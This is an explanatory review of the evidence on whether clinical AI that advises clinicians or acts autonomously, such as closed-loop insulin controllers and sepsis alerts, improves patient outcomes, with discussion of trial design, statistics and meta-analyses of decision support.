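# Clinical AI that advises and clinical AI that acts: the evidence on patient outcomes

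## What it means for clinical AI to advise or to act, and how benefit is measured

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that uses a patient's data to produce something that bears on their care, such as a warning, a risk score, a reading of a scan or a drug dose. The term is loose and covers both rules that doctors wrote by hand and models that learned from millions of records. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 1,200 AI-enabled tools, according to *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026), an account of a Stanford-Harvard review of the field.

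Most clinical AI gives its output to a clinician, who decides what to do with it. When that output is a patient-specific reminder, alert, score or recommendation, the software is called clinical decision support. A smaller group of systems acts without anyone approving each case, for example by changing an insulin dose or a ventilator setting, issuing a screening result or placing an order. Researchers have mostly tested each arrangement against usual care and seldom against the other, so it is hard to tell which does more for patients.

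### One task, three arrangements

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to measure their glucose, work out an insulin dose and take it, day and night. Software can take over some of that work or nearly all of it.

The FDA's *Product Classification*, a public list of device types, describes a continuous glucose monitor as a system that measures glucose automatically and transmits the readings to other devices. On its own, the monitor shows the wearer a glucose reading, and the wearer decides what to do. According to the *Product Classification*, a dose calculator uses the monitor's readings to calculate suggested insulin doses, which the wearer can take, change or ignore. An automated controller, listed separately, calculates the dose and commands a connected pump to deliver it.

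Insulet's Omnipod 5, an insulin pump system, includes a glucose sensor, a calculator for one-off doses (typically at meals) and a controller called SmartAdjust. According to the FDA's review of the controller, the *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, SmartAdjust recalculates insulin delivery every five minutes. It raises, lowers or pauses delivery to steer glucose toward a target that the user can set between 110 and 150 mg/dL. If sensor readings stop for 20 minutes, the pump gives no more than a preprogrammed background rate. The wearer can also switch the controller off. Such a device is called a closed loop because it repeatedly measures the patient, computes a treatment change and makes that change, without needing approval for each one.

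### Who authorizes the case

An advisory system is software whose output takes effect only if a clinician or the patient decides to act on it. An autonomous system is software whose output takes effect without a person approving that case, within limits set beforehand. People are still involved in autonomous systems. With an automated insulin controller, for example, someone prescribes the device and chooses the glucose target, and the wearer can stop it, but no one approves each dose.

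*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026), published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in November, makes a finer distinction between advising and acting, using a five-level scale. The insulin examples below are added for illustration and do not come from the paper.

| Level | Name | A possible version in insulin dosing | Does a person authorize each case? |
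|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | A monitor displays a glucose reading | Yes |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | A calculator suggests six units | Yes |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | A pump readies six units and waits for the wearer to confirm | Yes |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | A controller adjusts the flow within preset limits | No |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Software runs the whole regimen and revises the plan over months | No |

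At A2 the software prepares an action that a machine could carry out, but a person must give explicit, informed approval of the case before the action is released. A3 does not require that approval. Liu and Liu call the step from A2 to A3 the delegation boundary, and it also separates advisory systems (A0 to A2) from autonomous systems, which act (A3 and A4). *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, likewise distinguishes drafting a set of hospital orders for a clinician's approval from placing one, although the two can look almost identical on a screen.

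The scale is a proposal, and Liu and Liu say independent researchers still have to check whether different people would classify the same system the same way. They also regard greater autonomy as optional, so a higher level does not mean a better system.

The scale classifies a task and an action in a particular workflow, and one product can sit at several levels. The FDA's *What is the pancreas?* mentions "autonomous system for glycemic control" as another name for the closed loop. The device adjusts background insulin on its own, but Bruttomesso, Petrie and colleagues (2026) note in *Challenges in and opportunities for individualising diabetes technology* that current systems rely on the wearer counting carbohydrates at meals for the best results.

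Other institutions use the same words differently. The American Medical Association's *CPT Appendix S*, which guides the wording of US billing codes, sorts software into assistive, augmentative and autonomous according to its output. Software that reaches its own conclusion counts as autonomous even at Level I, where a physician must still accept or reject the recommendation. By the test of case-by-case approval, Level I software is advisory, while Levels II and III are autonomous. At Level II, someone has the opportunity to stop the action, but it goes ahead if no one does. At Level III, the software starts treatment or tests automatically, and a physician reviews its performance over time. The American Medical Association's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* counts 43 billing codes that follow the taxonomy, in fields that include cardiology and insulin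 dosing.

### Authority is not intelligence

A clinical system's autonomy is distinct from its capability. An insulin pump can follow a simple rule and stop without anyone's approval whenever glucose falls below a fixed threshold, while a language model that can work through a difficult diagnosis may only display text for a doctor to read. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which covers AI agents in general, treats autonomy as a design decision. A developer can make a capable agent stop for feedback at regular intervals and let a less capable one run alone on a simple, well-defined task. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* makes the same point about clinical software, noting that a highly capable system can have little delegated authority if a clinician must approve its actions beforehand.

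If a closed loop built on simple arithmetic does more good than an advisory system built on a powerful model, the reason might be that the closed loop acts without approval. It might equally be the algorithm or the task, since some treatments are easier to automate than others. To isolate the effect of acting without approval, a study has to keep the algorithm and the task the same.

### What researchers count

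A process measure records what care was given. *Types of Health Care Quality Measures*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), describes such measures as showing what a provider does to maintain or improve health. One example in the National Quality Forum's *Types of Performance Measures* (2015) is the share of patients who had an HbA1c test, which reflects average blood glucose over the past two to three months.

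A surrogate outcome is a measurement that a trial uses in place of a patient outcome. Under the FDA definition, it is expected to predict whether patients feel better, function better or live longer, but does not measure this directly. In diabetes, the usual surrogates are HbA1c and time in range, the share of the day that blood glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

A patient outcome is something that matters to the patient in itself, such as death, illness, disability or symptoms. One example is severe hypoglycemia, which is blood glucose so low that the person needs someone else's help.

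Trials rely on surrogates because, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* explains, they make a trial shorter, smaller and cheaper. The main SmartAdjust study, which the FDA summarized in its review, was large enough to measure a surrogate but too small to measure the effect on a rare harm. It followed 240 people for 13 weeks on the device. Among children, average time in range rose from 52.5% to 68.0%, or nearly four more hours a day, a change that a study of that size can easily detect. Severe hypoglycemia happened three times in the whole group, which is too few to tell whether the device prevents it or causes it.

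Surrogates can also mislead. HbA1c reflects an average, so it can improve while dangerous lows become more frequent.

Advisory and autonomous systems are also usually measured differently. A reminder works through a clinician, so the natural measure is whether the clinician ordered the test. A closed loop produces a stream of glucose readings, so researchers measure time in range. A ten-point gain in tests ordered is not comparable to a ten-point gain in time in range. Much of the research on medical AI measures neither. Handler describes a review of more than 500 studies in which nearly half tested models on exam-style questions and only 5% used real patient data.

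### How trials separate the software from everything else

The SmartAdjust study used a before-and-after design, comparing two weeks on participants' usual treatment with a later period on the device. Participants also received training and knew that a research team was following them, which could have improved their results, and people who join a study when their diabetes is going badly often improve regardless. The study had no control group that continued without the device, so researchers could not tell how much participants would have improved anyway.

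A randomized trial provides that comparison group by assigning the system at random, so the groups differ at the start only by chance. *Reducing the burden of diabetes through better care across the disease continuum* describes a trial of 319 adults with insulin-treated type 2 diabetes, in which automated insulin delivery raised time in range by 14 percentage points compared with glucose monitoring alone. On Liu and Liu's scale, this compares A3 with A0. No group received dose suggestions, so the trial cannot show how much of the gain good advice would have produced.

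Randomizing single patients works badly when the software changes a doctor's habits. A doctor who sees alerts for half of the patients on a ward may start treating the other half differently. A cluster-randomized trial avoids this by assigning whole groups, such as wards, clinics or towns. The SMARTDiabetes trial, for instance, covered 80 Chinese communities. (It tested a bundle of a patient app, family health promoters and decision support for primary care, so its results cannot isolate the software.)

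Randomizing clusters of patients, such as wards, reduces statistical power because patients in the same cluster resemble each other. The design effect measures this loss as 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per cluster and ρ is how closely patients within a cluster resemble each other, from 0 to 1. With 50 patients per ward and a ρ of 0.02, the design effect is 1.98, so 2,000 patients provide about as much information as 1,010 would in a trial that randomized patients individually.

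In a stepped-wedge trial, every cluster eventually gets the system, but the order is random. For example, twelve wards might switch over two at a time across six months. Hospitals like this design because every ward gets the system and technical staff can install it gradually. But more wards have the system in the later months, so the effect of a flu season or a new treatment protocol can be mistaken for an effect of the software unless the analysis adjusts for calendar time.

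### Reading the results

In a hypothetical trial with 1,000 patients in each group, 100 die under usual care and 80 die with the software. The difference is 2 percentage points, but chance alone can produce differences between groups. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. Intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the trial. Here the interval runs from 4.5 points fewer deaths to 0.5 points more. The result is not statistically significant, but it does not show that the software has no effect. With 10,000 patients per group and the same death rates, the interval would narrow to between 1.2 and 2.8 points fewer deaths.

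Many trials report an odds ratio instead. Odds are the number of people who had the event divided by the number who did not, so they are 100/900 under usual care and 80/920 with the software. Dividing the software's odds by the usual-care odds gives 0.78, which is close to the risk ratio of 0.80 because deaths were uncommon. When events are common, the two ratios differ more. If doctors order a vaccine for 60% of patients without a reminder and for 75% with one, the odds rise from 1.5 to 3. The odds ratio is 2, though only a quarter more patients got an order. Process measures often concern common events, so their odds ratios can make the change in care look larger than it was.

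Sometimes the new arrangement is expected to be only about as good as the old one, but faster or cheaper, which is a common argument for letting software act alone. A non-inferiority trial tests whether it is about as good. Researchers fix a margin in advance, say one extra death per 100 patients, and the new arrangement passes only if the whole confidence interval stays below that margin. An interval from 0.6 fewer deaths per 100 patients to 0.7 more would pass, but one from 2 fewer to 3 more would fail, even though it shows no statistically significant difference. How much extra harm to tolerate is a judgment, and with a generous margin, an arrangement that causes real harm can still pass.

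### The trial that would settle it

The cleanest study would test one algorithm on one kind of patient, with patients randomly assigned to three groups. One group would receive usual care. In the second, the algorithm's output would go to a clinician, who could follow or override it. In the third, the same output would take effect automatically. Comparing the second group with the first would show how the algorithm affects outcomes when clinicians decide whether to follow it. Comparing the third with the second would show whether clinician review helps or harms patients, since clinicians catch the software's mistakes but also delay or discard good recommendations.

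Such trials are rare, partly because they need many patients. The difference in effect between advice and action is probably smaller than that between action and usual care, and halving the effect a trial is designed to detect quadruples the number of patients it needs.

For some tasks, an advice group is hardly feasible. No one will approve 288 insulin adjustments a day, so an advisory version would have to adjust doses less often, which would make it a different algorithm. For other tasks, the automatic group is difficult to set up, because an ethics committee will want evidence of safety before it lets software treat patients without anyone approving each decision.

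Regulation probably discourages the comparison as well. Under the FDA's *Classification of the Insulin Therapy Adjustment Device* (2018), a device that recommends changes to insulin treatment must not be intended for automated dosing, so devices that advise and devices that act reach the market as separate products. Insulet also did not need a three-way trial for SmartAdjust. The FDA compared it with a controller already on the market and reviewed studies that had no control group.

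In most fields, advice and action can be compared only indirectly, by subtracting the effect of advice against usual care in one trial from the effect of action against usual care in another. If advice raises time in range by 4 points and automatic dosing raises it by 7, each give or take 3, acting appears better by 3 points. But the combined margin of error is about 4.2 points either way (the square root of 3² + 3²). The calculation also assumes that the patients and the usual care were similar in both trials, which they seldom are.

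## Why an accurate output may not help a patient

Developers usually describe a clinical AI system's accuracy with two figures. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom the system flags, and specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag. Neither figure measures what happens to patients afterwards. A correct flag helps a patient only if it leads to an effective treatment that the patient would otherwise have missed or received later.

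Researchers were studying this problem in diagnostic tests before AI became common in hospitals. Ferrante di Ruffano, Hyde and colleagues (2012), in *Assessing the value of diagnostic tests*, divided the route from a test to a patient's health into five steps: carrying out the test, considering the result, using it with other evidence to reach a diagnosis, choosing a treatment and delivering it. A failure at any step can cancel the benefit of a better test. An AI warning may also fail to help because clinicians are often already watching the patient and may have spotted the problem first.

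### From output to benefit

An alarm can help only if the patient has the disease, and when a disease is rare, most alarms are false. Suppose a system flags 80% of people with a disease and 15% of people without it. If 30 in 1,000 people have the disease, the system produces 24 correct alarms and about 146 false ones. If only 3 in 1,000 have it, the system produces about 2 correct alarms and 150 false ones, even though its sensitivity and specificity have not changed.

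A correct alarm also has to give the clinician new information. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested this with the Epic sepsis model, a widely used program that recalculates a patient's risk of sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection) every 20 minutes. They used records of 77,582 admissions to the University of Michigan's hospital. They measured the model's AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

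The model's AUROC was 0.87 when every score up to discharge was included. Counting only scores from before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis lowered it to 0.62. Also excluding scores from after clinicians had first ordered a relevant test or treatment, such as a blood culture or antibiotics, lowered it to 0.47. The model uses the health record, which contains those orders, so a high score may partly reflect a doctor's existing suspicion. The drop could overstate the problem, since a doctor can order a blood test without suspecting sepsis, and the earlier scores were based on less data. Still, the results give little evidence that the model identified patients before the staff did.

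An accurate output can help a patient only if someone acts on it in time. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues describe a trial in which PET scans identified lung cancer patients whose disease had spread too far for surgery to help. The scans did not reduce the number of patients who had their chests opened, because surgeons preferred to confirm the results with their usual staging operation. In another trial, a fast genetic test for respiratory infections did not speed up treatment, because physicians still waited for the slower bacterial results. But a rapid test of which antibiotics would work did help patients with pneumonia acquired on a ventilator. Results came 2.8 days earlier on average, and the patients had fewer days of fever and fewer days on the ventilator.

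AI outputs can fail at the same point. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*, a 2026 review, includes a trial of software that searched health records for signs of dementia. On its own, the software did not increase new diagnoses or diagnostic assessments (27.8% of patients were assessed with it and 29% without it). New diagnoses rose when clinics combined it with a patient questionnaire. Automatic action mainly addresses this kind of failure, because software that places the order itself does not depend on a busy clinician to respond. It cannot make a treatment more effective or help a patient whom both the doctor and the algorithm missed.

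Finally, the treatment has to work. *Defining the clinical pathway in Cochrane diagnostic test accuracy reviews* gives the example of a test that is 99% accurate for a condition with no effective treatment. Even when treatment exists, a more accurate reading may not change the outcome. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* cites a randomized trial in which software that interpreted fetal heart traces during labor did not improve outcomes for mothers or babies, though that result alone does not show which step failed.

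### Net benefit in a worked example

Because each link passes on only a share of the patients who reach it, the shares multiply. The harm from false alarms then has to come off the total:

net benefit = N × (prevalence × sensitivity × share not already noticed × chance of action × benefit of treatment − false-alarm rate × chance of action on a false alarm × harm)

N is the number of patients the software monitors. The false-alarm rate here is the number of false alarms divided by N. Benefit and harm must be in the same unit, such as the change in a patient's risk of death.

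In this invented example, a hospital runs sepsis alert software on 10,000 inpatients, 3% of whom have sepsis. The software detects 80% of sepsis cases and also produces 1,500 false alarms. Clinicians have not yet noticed the sepsis in 40% of the patients it correctly flags, and prompt treatment lowers those patients' risk of death by 5 percentage points. In one version, clinicians act on 50% of true alarms and 10% of false ones. In the other, treatment starts automatically after 95% of alarms, true or false.

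| | Clinicians decide | Automatic action |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 300 | 300 |
| Correct alarms | 240 | 240 |
| Correct alarms that are news to clinicians | 96 | 96 |
| Patients who gain earlier treatment | 48 | 91.2 |
| Deaths averted, before harms | 2.4 | 4.56 |
| Patients who get treatment they do not need | 150 | 1,425 |

Automatic action averts 2.16 more deaths than advice does, but it also gives 1,275 more people a treatment they do not need. It saves more lives overall only if the unneeded treatment kills fewer than about 0.17% of them, or one in 590. If the risk is 0.1%, automatic action saves about 3.1 lives overall and advice about 2.3. If it is 0.3%, automatic action saves 0.3 lives and advice about two.

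Halving the number of false alarms to 750 would double the threshold to 0.34%. The threshold also depends on what the software does. An automatic blood test is far less risky than an automatic course of drugs, but someone has to respond to the result, which brings back the delay that automation was supposed to remove. The example counts only deaths, though unneeded treatment also causes drug reactions and longer hospital stays.

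Here, raising sensitivity from 80% to 90% would increase the deaths averted by advice from 2.4 to only 2.7. If sensitivity stayed at 80% but clinicians acted on 60% of true alarms instead of 50%, advice would avert 2.88 deaths.

The example may overstate how often an alarm comes before clinicians notice sepsis. It assumes this happens for 32% of patients with sepsis (80% × 40%). In Kamran and colleagues' data, the comparable figure was about 20%, the share of sepsis patients whose score reached the hospital's alert level before any relevant order. If the formula uses 20% and everything else stays the same, advice prevents 1.5 deaths, automatic action prevents 2.85, and the threshold falls to about 0.11%.

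### When a correct detection does harm

Some patients with a correct diagnosis do not stand to gain from treatment, though the formula assumes they all do. Overdiagnosis is the detection of a real abnormality that would never have harmed the person if left undetected. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* distinguishes this from a false alarm, in which the suspicious finding turns out to be benign. An overdiagnosed cancer is a real cancer that would never have caused symptoms or death.

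Doctors cannot tell at diagnosis which cancers are overdiagnosed, so they manage them all alike. According to *Do health professionals know about overdiagnosis in screening*, people overdiagnosed through screening can suffer anxiety, insurance problems and the side effects of surgery, drugs or radiation, with no possible benefit. Thyroid cancer is an extreme case. *Beyond Overdiagnosis*, a 2026 review, reports estimates that, in well-resourced regions, almost half of cases in men and more than 80% in women may be overdiagnosed.

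Accuracy studies count the detection of a harmless cancer as a success. Suppose software finds 20 cancers that radiologists missed, and 8 of them would never have caused trouble. All 20 raise the software's measured sensitivity, but at most 12 patients can benefit, and the other 8 can only be harmed. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncology* raises this concern about AI for prostate cancer, where a disproportionate share of the extra lesions that software finds may be harmless. Blood tests for prostate cancer have already shown that finding more cases does not necessarily reduce deaths.

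Screening can reduce deaths even when it causes overdiagnosis. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that organized mammography reduces breast cancer deaths by roughly 20–30%, while estimates of overdiagnosis range from about 10% to more than 50%. But mammography may be unusual in having such evidence. AuntMinnie's *Study questions evidence that screening reduces mortality* describes a review of 39 screening tests for major diseases, which found that few had been shown in randomized trials to reduce deaths from the disease.

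### What happened when researchers put diagnostic tests on trial

Researchers can find out whether a test helps patients by randomly assigning them to different testing strategies and comparing their health after treatment. *Diagnostic tests often fail to lead to changes in patient outcomes* (2014) covered 140 such trials, which included 153 comparisons between strategies. Patient outcomes improved significantly in 28 comparisons, or 18%.

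How much a test changed treatment was a poor guide to how much it affected patients. The correlation was only 0.18, and chance could explain it. The analysis also found no significant correlation between accuracy and patient outcomes (−0.24, P = 0.51), but judging from these figures, only about ten comparisons had accuracy data, too few to rule out a real relationship.

*Systematic survey of randomized trials evaluating the impact of alternative diagnostic strategies* (El Dib, Tikkinen and colleagues, 2017) randomly sampled records from MEDLINE, a database of medical research, and found 103 eligible trials. Of these, 41 measured deaths, and only one found a significant difference. In that trial, patients with suspected lung cancer who had a PET scan died at a third of the rate of patients who had conventional staging. The scan may have saved lives there, but the same kind of scan changed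 nothing in the trial described earlier, which suggests that much depends on what doctors do with the result.

In 84 of the 103 trials, neither group had a strict protocol that tied test results to treatments. Clinicians could decide how to respond, so most of this evidence is about tests used as advice. It cannot show how the same tests would have performed if treatment had followed automatically.

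Most of the trials were also small, with a median of 248 patients. Forty found no significant difference in deaths, but El Dib and colleagues judged that only two of those had enough patients to detect a 25% reduction. The other 38 could easily have missed a reduction of that size.

### How many patients it takes to detect fewer deaths

Suppose 6% of patients die under usual care and an AI system would lower that to 5.5%, one life saved for every 200 patients. A standard formula gives the number of patients each group needs for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result:

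patients per group ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two death rates, 0.06 and 0.055, and 7.85 comes from the 80% chance of detecting the benefit and the usual 5% significance threshold. The trial needs about 34,000 patients per group, or 35,000 with a small allowance for dropouts. A trial with 2,000 per group would detect the same benefit only about one time in ten, so a null result from it would be weak evidence that the system does not work.

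Even 35,000 patients per group is enough only if the benefit isn't diluted by patients whose treatment doesn't change. In the invented sepsis example, the alert improves treatment for only 48 of the 1,740 patients it flags. This averts 2.4 deaths, which lowers mortality among flagged patients by 0.14 percentage points. If 6% of flagged patients would otherwise die, a trial that enrolled only flagged patients would need about 460,000 in each group to detect that reduction. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues point out that trials of tests often have to be orders of magnitude larger than trials of treatments.

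Trials of clinical AI have been much smaller than this. *Clinical impact and quality of randomized controlled trials* covered 65 trials of prediction tools, 28 of which used machine learning, and found a median of 435 patients per trial. In *Benefits and harms associated with the use of AI-related algorithmic decision-making systems*, Wilhelm, Steckelberg and Rebitschek (2024) searched a decade of research for preregistered studies that compared machine-learning advice with standard care and measured outcomes that matter to patients (they included length of hospital stay among these). They found 18 randomized trials and one cohort study, with a median of 243 patients.

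Twelve of those 19 studies reported a benefit, but only four of the trials had a low risk of bias. Only eight studies documented adverse events, so the harms are mostly unknown. Small trials can also exaggerate the benefits they report, because a difference has to look very large to be statistically significant. In a trial of 243 patients with a 6% death rate, the software would have to prevent nearly all of the roughly seven deaths expected in its group for the difference to be significant.

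Counts of positive trials can overstate the benefit to patients. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026) classed 40 of 54 randomized trials of AI as positive. But it counted diagnostic accuracy as a clinical outcome, so a trial could be rated positive without any patient becoming healthier. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, another 2026 review, concluded that these systems change what clinicians do, but that there is much less evidence that they change what happens to patients.

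Jenna Wiens, who also worked on the Michigan sepsis evaluation, and Anna Goldenberg of the University of Toronto wrote about this problem in *Nature Medicine* in April 2026. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Viewpoint*, they argue that research has concentrated on how algorithms perform on past or tightly controlled data, which does not establish that the algorithms help patients. They call for more randomized trials and other prospective studies with patient-centered outcomes, and for monitoring after hospitals adopt a system. They partly blame funding, which tends to go to building new models instead of the slower and costlier work of testing them, according to the newsletter Dose of AI (2026).

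Another trial of a few hundred patients would not, on its own, settle much about deaths. Large trials are easier to run for software than for most treatments, because a hospital can switch an alert on for some patients or wards and measure the results from its existing records. One trial in Ceccarelli and colleagues' review covered 288,832 clinical interactions.

Smaller trials can still be useful if they measure the steps between a system's output and the patient's outcome, as well as the outcome itself. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* recommends that researchers state in advance how they expect a system to help and then measure that mechanism directly. For a sepsis alert, that would mean recording how many alarms came before any treatment order, how many led to earlier antibiotics and how many patients received antibiotics they did not need.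 In the lung cancer trial where PET scans failed to reduce surgery, researchers had kept records of this kind and could trace the failure to the surgeons' preference for operating rather than to the scans.

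## Pooled trials of reminders and decision support

Most trials of clinical software are too small to detect a change in deaths, but researchers can combine them in a meta-analysis, which averages their results and gives larger trials more weight. Most of these meta-analyses cover reminders and other rule-based decision support, which hospitals and clinics were testing long before machine learning became common. These trials generally compared advice with usual care, so they allow only indirect comparisons between advice and automatic action.

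### How a reminder works

A reminder starts with a trigger in the health record, such as a doctor opening a patient's file or ordering a drug. The software checks the patient's data against a rule that people wrote in advance. One rule might apply to patients on warfarin, a blood thinner, whose doctor has just ordered trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can raise the risk of bleeding. If the data match the rule, a message appears. The clinician can accept the advice, for example by canceling the order, or override it.

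*Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems* (Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues, 2013) describes a New Zealand trial in which family doctors saw a slowly flashing icon when they opened the file of a patient due for diabetes screening. Clicking the icon opened a short message, and the icon kept flashing until someone marked the screening complete. Doctors can easily ignore a message like this, but an interruptive alert pops up on the screen and requires a response.

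A badly written rule can send an alert to the wrong person. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert meant to make hospital staff check a newly admitted patient's home medications. It also fired when an outpatient clinician opened the record.

### Effects on care and on health

*Effects of Computerized Clinical Decision Support Systems on Practitioner Performance* (Garg et al., 2005) reviewed 100 controlled trials, not all of them randomized. Decision support improved clinicians' performance in 62 of the 97 trials that measured it (64%). Reminders improved it most often, in 16 of 21 trials. But patient outcomes improved in only 7 of the 52 trials that measured them (13%). This count doesn't distinguish small trials that missed a real benefit from large trials that ruled one out, so it cannot show that the other 45 systems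 had no benefit for patients.

Pooling the data partly solves that problem. *Effectiveness of computerized decision support systems linked to electronic health records* (Moja, Kwag and colleagues, 2014) combined 16 randomized trials that reported deaths, with 37,395 patients and 2,282 deaths. The risk ratio was 0.96 (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.08). About 6% of patients died in each group, according to a summary by Barry, a physician writing for the American Academy of Family Physicians. At that death rate, the interval runs from about 9 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients to 5 more. The pooled trials found no clear effect on deaths, but they could not rule out the fall from 6% to 5.5% used in the earlier sample-size calculation, which would be a risk ratio of 0.92.

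The result for illness looked better, with decision support lowering the risk by 18% in nine trials with 13,868 patients (risk ratio 0.82, 0.68 to 0.99). Moja and colleagues warned that selective reporting could explain this. For instance, a trial might record ten complications and publish only the ones that improved. Because the confidence interval almost reaches 1, even a small bias of this kind could account for the statistical significance.

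*Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) is the largest of these analyses, covering 108 studies with about 1.2 million patients and 10,790 clinicians. Decision support raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points (4.0 to 7.6). The gain was 4.4 points for prescribing, 5.9 for vaccination and 6.8 for ordering tests. In the median control group, 39.4% of patients received the recommended care, so decision support would raise the figure to about 45%. The odds ratio was 1.43, but the relative increase in patients receiving the care was only about 15%.

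Thirty of the trials also reported clinical endpoints, such as reaching a blood pressure target, bleeding or death. The median improvement was 0.3 percentage points, and the middle half of results ranged from 0.7 points worse to 1.9 points better. Among trials that measured blood pressure itself, the median diastolic reading fell by 1 mm Hg and the median systolic reading rose by 1.

Improvements in care lead to smaller improvements in health partly because only some of the patients who receive a treatment benefit from it. If a drug brings one in ten of the people who take it to their target, prescribing it to 5.8 more patients in every 100 raises the share at target by about 0.6 points. Kwan and colleagues argue that a small gain is still worthwhile for care with a proven benefit, such as vaccination. A small gain may not justify another interruption when the care has a weaker link to health.

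### Why some systems do better

Results varied widely around the average. In the most successful quarter of the trials that Kwan and colleagues pooled, the gain in recommended care ranged from 10 to 62 points. I², the share of variation between trials that chance does not explain, was 76%. Gains were about 14 points larger in pediatric settings and 3 points larger where few patients had been receiving the recommended care beforehand, but accounting for both factors left the variation almost unchanged.

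Roshanov and colleagues looked for features that distinguished successful systems in 162 randomized trials. They counted a system as successful if it improved either care or patient outcomes, and 94 systems (58%) did. The odds of success were:

- 11.2 times as high if clinicians had to give a reason for overriding the advice (2.0 to 63.7)
- 4.4 times as high if the system's developers ran the trial (1.7 to 11.4)
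- 2.8 times as high if patients received advice as well as clinicians (1.1 to 7.2)
- 0.37 times as high if the advice appeared inside an electronic charting or ordering system (0.17 to 0.80)

The last result is surprising, since advice inside the ordering system appears where the doctor is already working. Roshanov and colleagues suggest that it also has to compete with many other alerts there. In Garg and colleagues' review, too, trials run by a system's developers were more likely to find better performance (74%, against 28% of other trials). Developers may know how to make their own systems work, or they may be more inclined to design and report trials favorably. Automatic prompts were associated with better results in Garg and colleagues' review but not in Roshanov and colleagues' later one.

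Kwan and colleagues also found larger gains when clinicians had to document a reason for declining the advice (4.8 points more, 0.1 to 9.6) and when they could carry out the recommended action from within the system (4.4 points more, 0.9 to 7.9). With the second feature, the software prepares the order, but a person still has to approve it. Nobody assigned these features at random, so they may reflect something else, such as a better-run hospital. If the 4.4-point difference is real, making good advice easier to follow would achieve some of what automatic action might.

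Making advice harder to refuse can backfire. Roshanov and colleagues describe a trial of an alert about the warfarin and antibiotic combination. To override it, prescribers had to enter a diagnosis of one particular type of pneumonia and confirm that it was still active, or contact a pharmacist. The alert was very effective at stopping the orders. But *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reports that it also delayed the antibiotic for patients who needed it and caused some patients' warfarin to be stopped by mistake. The researchers ended the trial early, although Bell and colleagues say these problems did not lead to worse outcomes.

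### Overrides and alert fatigue

Clinicians override most drug-interaction alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reports a pooled override rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. For decision support more broadly, *A systematic review of clinicians’ acceptance and use of clinical decision support* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 60 study arms in which uptake was 34.2%.

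The usual explanation is alert fatigue, in which clinicians see so many alerts, or so many irrelevant ones, that they stop paying attention even to important ones. The volume can be high. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a health system where interruptive alerts fired 53,106 times a month for hospital inpatients and took up about 71 hours of clinicians' time, or less than five seconds per alert.

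However, a high override rate does not prove that clinicians are fatigued. They may already know about a drug interaction and plan to monitor the patient, or the alert may be wrong. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, found that only one of 22 systematic reviews gave a working definition of alert fatigue. They argue that a fatigued clinician would override all types of alert at similar rates. In one study they discuss, drug-interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate, which suggests that clinicians were misjudging those alerts in particular. They recommend measuring fatigue as a significant and lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline.

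The effect of automatic action also depends on how often overrides are appropriate. Suppose clinicians override 80 of every 100 alerts. Software that enforced every alert would correct 8 errors and block 72 correct orders if 10% of those overrides were mistakes, but would correct 72 errors and block 8 correct orders if 90% were. Estimates of inappropriate overrides in the studies in O'Sullivan and colleagues' review range from 3.2% to more than 90%, so these studies do not establish which case is closer to the truth.

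There is also little evidence that drug-interaction alerts help patients. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, found eight controlled studies with 43,413 patients. The alerts changed prescribing (odds ratio 2.08, 1.01 to 4.27) but did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they targeted (0.86, 0.56 to 1.34). Deaths were too rare to show an effect either way.

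Studies with weaker designs report benefits more often. In Bell and colleagues' review of prescribing alerts, 50 of 56 non-randomized studies found that prescribing improved, compared with 8 of 13 randomized trials. Most of the 56 compared prescribing before and after the alert appeared, and only 12 accounted for seasonal changes.

### Has machine learning changed the results?

A clinician usually still has to respond to the alert when a machine-learning model replaces the handwritten rule. Kwan and colleagues predicted in 2020 that alerts from even the best algorithms would be limited by the same modest effects on clinicians' behavior.

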